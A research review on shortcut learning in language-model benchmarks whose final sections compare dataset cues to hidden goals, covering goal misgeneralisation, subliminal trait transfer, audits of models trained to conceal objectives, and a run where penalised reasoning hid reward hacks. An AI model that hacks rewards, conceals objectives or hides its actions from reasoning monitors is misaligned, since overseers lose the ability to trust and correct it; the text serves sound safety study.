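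No experiment that planted cues in labelled data used one as weak as "to". Even at the lowest strength in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, "honestly" appeared in 60% of five-star reviews and none of the one-star reviews. A closer test would plant a hundred words that each shift the probability of a label by about two percentage points, then train several sizes of one model family on the same data. Reversing the cues one at a time and then all together would show whether larger models combine more of them.

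## Comparisons of model sizes on existing benchmarks

Planted cues may not resemble natural ones, so researchers have also compared models on existing benchmarks. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the strongest claim about these comparisons, arguing that models exploit ever smaller correlations as they become more powerful. They point to six datasets whose builders had filtered out easy examples. Later models essentially solved each one within a year or two.

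| Dataset | Task | First baseline | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choosing what happens next in a video | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | The same, with how-to articles added | 47% | 93% |
| ReCoRD | Filling in a missing name in a news story | 47% | 94% |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 47 (F1) | 88 (F1) |
| αNLI | Choosing the likelier explanation of events | 69% | 92% |
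| WinoGrande | Deciding which of two things a sentence refers to | 79% | 90% |

The scores alone don't show whether the later models found subtler cues or were better at the task.

### How adversarial filtering works

SWAG and HellaSwag both use adversarial filtering, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, describe in detail. Each SWAG question gives a video caption and four possible continuations. One is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. The builders generate far more wrong endings than they need, then select among them:

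1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, replace the generated endings that the classifier recognises easily.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

SWAG's wrong endings were filtered using shallow classifiers, including one that ignored word order, and people then removed any wrong endings that seemed realistic. The filter can only remove cues that its classifier is able to use. BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG, while the best earlier model, built on a pretrained network called ELMo, scored 59%.

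When Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly above the ELMo model's score on the complete questions. The filter had therefore left strong cues in the endings. This is good evidence that a stronger model can exploit cues that a weaker filter misses, but it doesn't show how much BERT relied on them when it also saw the context.

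For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used the large version of BERT as the filter and generated the endings with the original GPT, a better language model than the one used for SWAG. With endings from SWAG's model, filtering never brought BERT's accuracy below about 75%, but with GPT's endings for the video captions, accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the finished dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

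A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues conclude that BERT had mostly learned patterns specific to SWAG. But they had also selected HellaSwag's wrong endings to fool BERT, which would lower its score regardless of what it had learned from SWAG.

Stronger models can find cues in HellaSwag too. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model, which was given only the endings, reached 87%, close to the 93% at which Schwartz and Stanovsky consider the dataset solved. The model that scored 93% could have relied mainly on such cues, but its score doesn't show that it did.

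### Answer options without the question

On the effect of model size, Schwartz and Stanovsky cite *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), which compares the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with five smaller models pretrained on the same data. The researchers did not fine-tune the models. They scored each answer option by the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. For the answer-only baseline, they left out the question.

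In each cell below, the first figure is answer-only accuracy and the second is accuracy with the question. PIQA is about everyday physical tasks, and Social IQa is about people's feelings and motives.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 / 28.0 | 60.2 / 62.6 | 48.5 / 51.3 | 35.5 / 42.0 |
| 117 million | 29.2 / 33.5 | 62.1 / 65.5 | 50.8 / 52.0 | 36.1 / 43.7 |
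| About 400 million | 35.6 / 44.1 | 65.9 / 70.9 | 49.9 / 52.2 | 36.0 / 45.6 |
| About 1.4 billion | 43.2 / 56.7 | 68.4 / 74.4 | 49.7 / 58.1 | 35.8 / 46.9 |
| About 7 billion | 50.4 / 69.5 | 70.0 / 77.4 | 52.4 / 64.6 | 36.9 / 48.1 |
| 280 billion | 57.0 / 79.1 | 73.2 / 80.5 | 50.8 / 71.1 | 36.3 / 50.2 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |

On HellaSwag and PIQA, larger models are clearly better at choosing the correct answer without seeing the question, but on WinoGrande and Social IQa, answer-only accuracy stays close to chance at every size. The results support Schwartz and Stanovsky's claim on two of the four benchmarks.

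Including the question also helps larger models more than smaller ones on all four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, it raises accuracy by 2.2 points for the smallest model and 22.1 for the largest. The WinoGrande results fit the hypothesis that larger models have learned more of the task, because accuracy rises by 20 points while the options alone give no information about the answer. However, this baseline would not detect a cue that links a word in the sentence to a word in the answer.

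The HellaSwag results are harder to interpret. The models had not trained on its questions, so they could not have learned its builders' habits from labelled examples. Their answer-only scores measure how much more probable the right ending is as ordinary text. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation questions and found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them. One such ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". A model with a better command of English will give such an ending a lower probability. The nonsense is a dataset bias because it comes from the program that wrote the endings, but a model needs some knowledge of language to use it.

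Chizhov and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. Without the question, accuracy fell from 62% to 47% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and from 84% to 62% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. Across all their tests, about 68% of predictions stayed the same, and they conclude that the question does not play a decisive role in those cases. This conclusion is too strong, because a model could use the question when it is present and reach the same answer another way when it is missing. If the Qwen model's successes with and without the question were unrelated, it would be right both times on 52% of the questions (0.84 × 0.62), compared with the measured 60%.

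Srikanth and Rudinger raise the same objection for NLI. They found that RoBERTa mostly used the premise despite the cues in its training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends their tests to more tasks and finds that some models do rely on such cues even when given the full input, depending on the task and dataset.

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests 12 large language models on 820 questions selected to expose reliance on the answer options. The questions come from six commonsense datasets with high answer-only accuracy. None of the models appeared to rely on the options alone when it could also see the question. Larger models' growing ability to use the options is well documented, but there is much less evidence that they depend on it in normal use.

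### Two tests of word overlap

A better model clearly relies less on word overlap, a known cue. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on MNLI's high-overlap examples, in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
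| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large made about half as many errors as BERT-base on the non-entailed HANS pairs, and a little over a third as many on the MNLI ones. Larger models therefore do not exploit every correlation more than smaller ones do. The problem looks more serious on HANS, where overlap almost always leads BERT-base to the wrong answer, than on MNLI, where it does so at most about one time in six.

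All three hypotheses about larger models predict better scores on HANS, so those scores cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. Scores on MNLI examples cannot either, because the same crowdworkers wrote the training data, and any cues that researchers have not identified will still point to the right label.

The improvement may also have little to do with size. RoBERTa-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, but it was also pretrained on about ten times as much text. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the base version of both models, and BERT scored 52.4% on HANS overall and RoBERTa 74.5%. Joshi and colleagues' figures average to 56% for BERT-base and 78% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-base already has most of the advantage, which suggests that pretraining matters more than size here, although this comparison across papers is rough.

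### Larger models with and without examples in the prompt

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* reports the opposite trend for models given instructions instead of fine-tuning. Its test collection, Shortcut Suite, contains 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs and 3,000 pairs of each of the three HANS types. The researchers also made altered versions of the MNLI pairs. They added a negated truism such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis in one version, repeated phrases like "red is red" in another, and rewrote the premise in biblical English in a third.

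They tested eight models, including GPT-4, and concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, whether the prompt contains only instructions or also a few worked examples. The Llama 2 chat models allow the most direct comparison. The table gives their accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs.

| Prompt | What the hypothesis reuses | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Words in any order | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
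| Instructions only | A continuous run of words | 46.4% | 6.0% | 53.8% |
| Instructions only | A complete grammatical unit | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| With examples | Words in any order | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| With examples | A continuous run of words | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| With examples | A complete grammatical unit | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| With examples and reasoning | Words in any order | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |
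| With examples and reasoning | A continuous run of words | 37.7% | 37.2% | 54.0% |
| With examples and reasoning | A complete grammatical unit | 42.1% | 32.6% | 38.4% |

With three MNLI examples in the prompt, accuracy fell steeply as model size increased, and the largest model answered "entailment" almost every time. With instructions alone, accuracy showed no such trend. The 70B model did slightly better than the 7B model on all three types, and the 13B model was by far the worst on two. GPT-4 also beat GPT-3.5 on all three. Among the newer Llama 3 models, the 70B version did better than the 8B version when the words were in any order (96.8% against 89.2%) but much worse on complete grammatical units (11.1% against 40.1%).

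In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) review other work on prompted models and also conclude that scale does not reduce shortcut use and may increase it. One explanation they discuss is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including any skew in them. But the three randomly chosen MNLI pairs used as examples in Shortcut Suite could hardly have taught the overlap rule, so they may have strengthened a preference for entailment that the model already had.

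Causes other than size are possible. ChatGLM3, with just 6 billion parameters, scored 0% on all three types when given examples. The choice of examples also matters. Taking GPT-3.5's examples from the shortcut datasets instead of MNLI raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with words in any order from 38.7% to 90.3%.

The smallest Llama model may also look robust only because it could barely do the task, since a model that answers almost at random will not follow any cue consistently. With instructions alone, it scored 42.1% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where guessing gives 33%.

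The added negation lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%, but Llama 2 70B's only from 57.7% to 52.4%. GPT-4 predicted contradiction more often, as a model relying on negation would. However, its accuracy also had further to fall because it started higher, and an irrelevant remark about green and red may confuse a model for other reasons.

### Several cues at once

If larger models give little weight to each of many cues, they should pass tests for single cues but fail when many cues mislead them together. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* comes closest to testing this. GPT-5.1 first labeled sets of 3,000 human-written premise-hypothesis pairs that shared one cue, with the three labels equally common in each set. It answered "entailment" for 43.1% of the pairs with high word overlap, 40.7% of those with similar meanings, 39.5% of those containing a word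 like "might" and 39.4% of those with a much shorter hypothesis. An unbiased model would give that answer for near 33.3% of the pairs, so each known cue still has a modest effect.

They then generated 6,000 pairs that combine these four cues with a fifth, the pronoun "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. All five cues favour entailment. Each pair in a second set contains three of the five cues. The first three models in the table answered without extended reasoning, and the last three used it.

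| Model | MNLI | HANS | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 49.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 68.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 81.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 82.3% | 63.4% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

(In a second table, the paper gives 59.1% for Qwen3 with three cues, without explaining the difference.)

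The three open models score lower on the combined sets than on HANS, a result the researchers emphasise, but guessing also scores higher on HANS because it has only two possible answers. Relative to chance, Gemma does better with three cues than on HANS. The clear drop is between three cues and five.

Some of that drop may come from the labels. In one example, the premise says that Alex, a constable, patrols the city, and the hypothesis says that he probably patrols the city. The label is neutral because Alex could be a woman. Many readers would take "he" to mean Alex and answer "entailment". A third of the pairs are labeled neutral, so a model that always read the pronoun this way and made no other mistakes would score 66.7%, close to Claude's 63.4%. This reading of the pronoun cannot explain the whole drop, because the models also made many errors on contradictions.

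Larger models generally did better on the combined sets. Among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones gave "entailment" a slightly lower average probability on the five-cue set, which mildly supports the idea that larger models rely less on all cues. The drop from three cues to five is what one would expect if the models add up many weak cues. But the drop was about 15 points for both the 8B and 235B models, so it does not show that larger models spread their reliance over more cues. The test provides little evidence about substitution, since all five cues were already known.

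### Reasoning models

Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 70.7% to 87.9% with three cues, but only from 55.8% to 57.1% with five. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compares models with and without reasoning in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of them when models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw the answer options alone. Reasoning therefore seems to help models use the question more than it helps them exploit the options.

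*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares the multiple-choice and free-form answers of 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models tended to do significantly better on multiple choice than on free-form answers when they could reason after seeing the options. When they had to finish reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-form performance. Stronger models evidently gain from the options, but much of this gain may come from ordinary test-taking strategies, such as substituting each option into an equation, which don't depend on the test writers' habits.

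A similar problem exists in harder subjects. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes frontier models that reach correct answers on science benchmarks through invalid shortcuts. Countermeasures based on experts' advice lowered the models' accuracy by varying amounts. The shortcuts bypass the reasoning a question is meant to test, which can happen even when no cue is linked to a label. This is a reason to distrust high scores, but it doesn't support any one of the three hypotheses about size.

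### Why scores rarely identify the cue

In most benchmark questions, the cues and the task point to the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which the model used. Even when a model answers correctly without seeing the question, there can be several explanations. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which takes real knowledge.

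*BenchMarker* separates these cases by asking GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut if the models get the answer right but the question wrong. This rules out the explanation that the models inferred the question from the options, but it doesn't identify the cue they used. A model may name a cue in its written reasoning, but it may not have used that cue.

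Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones because they can show that a cue misled the model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o's errors on questions about images to look for cues that nobody had listed in advance. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions incorrectly. It proposed a misleading cue for 1,717 of these errors, and human annotators accepted 194. For each accepted cue, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

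The researchers could therefore confirm a specific cue for only about 1% of the errors. Some of the others were probably ordinary failures, and some may involve cues that neither GPT-4o nor the annotators could recognise.

They also tested models of different sizes on the confirmed cues:

| Model | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 42.6% | 73.1% |
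| Llama 3.2 90B | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions and worse when a misleading cue was present, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. The Qwen models show no such pattern. Both Llama differences are small, and the cues came from GPT-4o's mistakes, so they may not be the ones that most affect either model family.

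## Dataset shortcuts as an analogy for hidden goals

A high benchmark score rarely shows which cue a model used. Researchers in AI safety worry about a similar problem with goals. A system that behaves well throughout training may be pursuing a proxy goal, an aim it acquired because that aim went together with the intended one during training. The analogy with dataset shortcuts has four premises:

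1. The training data fit several rules, and only one of them is the intended rule.
2. The model may learn one of the others.
3. A test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot reveal this.
4. A more capable model may learn rules that its testers have not imagined.

### The CoinRun agent

For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right"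 earned the same reward.

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its coin count alone can be misleading. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that moved right and jumped at random. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

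"Go right" and "go to the wall" also fit the training levels equally well. To test which rule the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and critic had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same rewards.

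### How well the premises hold

The first premise holds for both labels and goals, but real training data rarely fit two rules equally well. Even MNLI contains some pairs that break the word-overlap rule, and a few exceptions can be enough to change what a model learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

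Exceptions do not always work so well. In a maze game, an agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was at first always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A general-purpose language model's training data are much more varied than these games and distinguish between many more rules, but nobody can list the rules that still fit the data equally well.

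The second premise is only that a model may learn the wrong rule, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. RoBERTa mostly used the premise sentence in NLI, despite the cues in its training data. It is also hard to predict which rule a model will learn. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although the rewards had not favoured colour over shape.

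Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to pick up than the intended goal, or that occur more often than the reward. In one game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

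The third premise is true when two rules agree on everything the source produces. An agent that only runs to the right will do well on any number of new levels if the coin is always at the right-hand end. If the source produces some exceptions, the test set will contain them too. An average score will usually hide the problem, but a tester can see it by scoring the exceptions separately.

Testing for goals is also difficult because a capable model, unlike a classifier that relies on word overlap, might recognise a test and behave as intended only while the test lasts.

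The fourth premise has the least support. Experiments on model size give mixed results for dataset cues, and the clearest cases of substitution come from debiasing rather than from increasing model size. Huang and colleagues found that larger models retain rarer signals, which makes the premise plausible but does not establish it. The CoinRun experiments do not compare networks of different sizes.

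### Whether a shortcut is evidence of a goal

A shortcut maps an input to a label, while a goal guides actions across situations, including new ones that call for different actions. A classifier that relies on word overlap will mislabel some sentences, but it won't look for sentences with more overlap or try to conceal its rule. Experiments on shortcuts therefore do not show that models have goals. A model with a harmful goal also might not use any dataset cues.

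One reply is that both are cases of underdetermined generalisation. The training data are consistent with several rules, and the network's design and training method determine which one the model learns. The work of Langosco and colleagues supports both positions. They compare goal misgeneralisation to the use of unreliable features in supervised learning, and describe their own coin and maze tasks as underspecified. But they also argue that goal misgeneralisation is a separate category with its own dangers, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent only causes accidents.

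Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation tries to separate agents from simpler systems. It compares two explanations of a path τ through an environment. The path may come from an agent pursuing some reward R, or from a "device" d, a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here η is the weight each reward or rule has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the intended reward is low but the agent explanation is, on average, more probable. In a test on a 20 by 20 grid, when paths from many starting points all led to the goal's old location, the probability that they came from an agent was 0.9999. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it was 0.07.

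But these paths were artificial, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The CoinRun agent might count as a device under a suitable definition, since "press right, and jump at obstacles" is a rule that maps each image to an action and would explain much of what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, and do not claim that the agent searches for plans internally.

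CoinRun therefore connects the two fields better than a classifier does, but it supports only part of the analogy. It shows that training can produce a competent system that follows the wrong rule and still scores well. Claims that a model plans or conceals its aims need other evidence.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that never mention it, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

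1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used about 25,800 lists. A student trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

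A dataset bias links a label to a cue in the input, so a tester can remove or reverse the cue. Here, the number lists don't mention animals and the questions about animals contain no number lists, so the questions have no cue to reverse. The student's behaviour changes as a side effect of learning to imitate the teacher's numbers.

The effect also depends on which model learns from the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured this with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability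 than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When one was Pythia and the other OLMo, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

Part of the signal is still an ordinary statistical pattern. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A frequency test like the one Gardner and colleagues used on words could have shown that the teacher favoured certain numbers, but not that those numbers would make a student prefer a particular animal.

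Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, because in their experiments it peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training and 13% when tested without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model.

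Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found a steady decline as the rank increased, with no such peak. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference but needed far more data. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model too, so the effect is not specific to LoRA, though it depends heavily on how the student is trained.

Feng and colleagues also found that weight penalties and additional distinct examples strengthen the transfer. Other researchers have proposed penalties that keep a model close to its original state as a defence against emergent misalignment, but such penalties could make subliminal learning worse.

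A related method, logit-linear selection, is closer to a dataset bias. Nobody generates new text. The researchers take existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and score each pair by how much an instruction s shifts the teacher towards the preferred answer r⁺ and away from the rejected answer r⁻:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)].

Here p is the prompt and π is the probability the teacher assigns to an answer. If the preferred answer is twice as probable as the rejected one without the instruction and six times as probable with it, w is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the trait in the instruction. Every pair is genuine, so the trait comes only from which pairs are selected, much as in Gardner and colleagues' model, where people discard some of the examples they think of.

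A fondness for cats is far from a goal, since the student only names an animal. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Fine-tuning data can therefore transmit misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences, even when a reader finds nothing wrong with the data.

### A biased teacher and a stronger student

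A student model can also inherit its teacher's reliance on an ordinary cue, which matters if people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers study a version of this problem by fine-tuning a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker one. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses when this still happens if the data contain a spurious cue.

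In their example, the models tell cows from camels, and most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The minority group consists of photos with an unusual background. Its share is η_l in the labelled data that train the teacher, η_u in the photos that the teacher labels for the student, and η_t in the test. In a simplified regression model with plenty of photos for the student, and with a teacher and student that represent the background in unrelated ways, their errors are proportional to

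teacher: p_T + (η_t − η_l)² M,

student: 1 + (η_u − η_l)² M.

p_T, which is at least 2, reflects how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is, and M measures how strongly the teacher separates usual backgrounds from unusual ones. Suppose p_T is 2, M is 20, the test is balanced (η_t = 0.5) and the teacher's data are nearly balanced (η_l = 0.4). The teacher's error is then 2.2. If the minority share of the student's photos is also 0.4, the student's error is 1.0. If that share is only 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the teacher's, however many photos the student is trained on.

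The reason is that the teacher's labelling errors depend on the background. The student averages over these errors, which largely cancel when the student's photos have the same mix of backgrounds as the teacher's. If the mix is different, some of the error remains and the student learns it.

Experiments on four image datasets fit this result. When the teacher had learned from biased data, training the student on a more balanced set of photos reduced the student's advantage over the teacher, although balancing normally helps against a spurious cue. Liu and colleagues recovered some of that advantage by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels. The retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons without needing background labels.

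The theory has little bearing on the fourth premise, because it assumes that the stronger model separates the animal from the background at least as well as the weaker one. It doesn't cover a cue that only the student can detect. The experiments trained only a final layer on top of image models, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to language models. Still, the result shows that a more capable student supervised by a weaker model does not always correct its teacher's biases.

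### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The evidence closest to hidden goals comes from audits, in which some researchers train a model to hide an objective and others try to find it. In the best-known audit, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, for example that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model detected the objective.

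This objective resembles a goal more than a single shortcut does, because it explains the model's behaviour across recipes, computer code and many other requests. But the researchers gave the model this objective, so the audit does not show how often ordinary training produces such objectives.

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with a language model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a tendency to invent citations. The auditor questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The table gives the average success rate when the auditor had one tool besides ordinary chat.

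| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to produce many varied prompts. Without that help, they did no better than ordinary chat.

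One hidden behaviour closely resembles a shortcut because a single cue about the user changed the model's answers. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this by chatting with the model. When it had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with another.

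Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which were trained on examples of the behaviour and had stricter training against revealing it. A natural dataset bias is more like the examples than the documents, because the data follow the pattern without describing it.

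Planted behaviours may still be easier to find than natural ones, which emerge in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while natural behaviours may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones.

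### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers evidence that BERT never provided. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests how much this helps. The researchers planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answer clinical questions, then had an automated auditor look for them. When the auditor could only send prompts, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's reasoning explicitly used the bias when it gave the biased answer. The auditor was most successful with race and least successful with age.

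This source of evidence is fragile. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of hacks fell by 61%, but the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

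Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, so less hacking does not explain why the model discussed it less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

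A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have grown to 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have become about four times as common, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The 61% drop is much larger, probably because it measures how often hacking-related words appeared rather than the number of hacks.

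This resembles the debiasing experiments, except that the model changed what it wrote about its behaviour instead of the cue it used. Ordinary training with a penalty for mentioning hacks was enough to make the model mention them less often, so the result does not show that the model had a goal of deceiving anyone. For a tester who relies on the reasoning, though, the effect is the same as concealment.

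### Which detection methods carry over

Testers can look for hidden goals as they look for dataset cues, by changing the situation. Moving the coin in CoinRun is like building the HANS challenge set, and the permeable wall is like a second challenge set that separates two wrong rules. Both tests depend on someone thinking of the coin or the wall first. Placing coins at random is more like testing on text from new writers, and it can expose a rule that nobody has named. Such tests also have to be hard for a capable model to distinguish from ordinary use.

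Attribution methods can also be used to look for hidden goals, but they have the same problems there as they do with dataset shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues used gradients to see which parts of the screen affected the critic's value estimates. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they could not tell from these maps whether the coin mattered too, and the direction of the effects was often hard to interpret. Comparing the estimates for images with and without a coin gave a clearer answer.

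The statistical tests for single words are mostly unsuitable for detecting hidden goals, because they compare each word with a label and a goal has no label in the data. Weak learners are even less suitable. They already miss dataset cues that only a large model can learn, and a goal that becomes apparent over a long series of actions would be at least as hard for them to detect.

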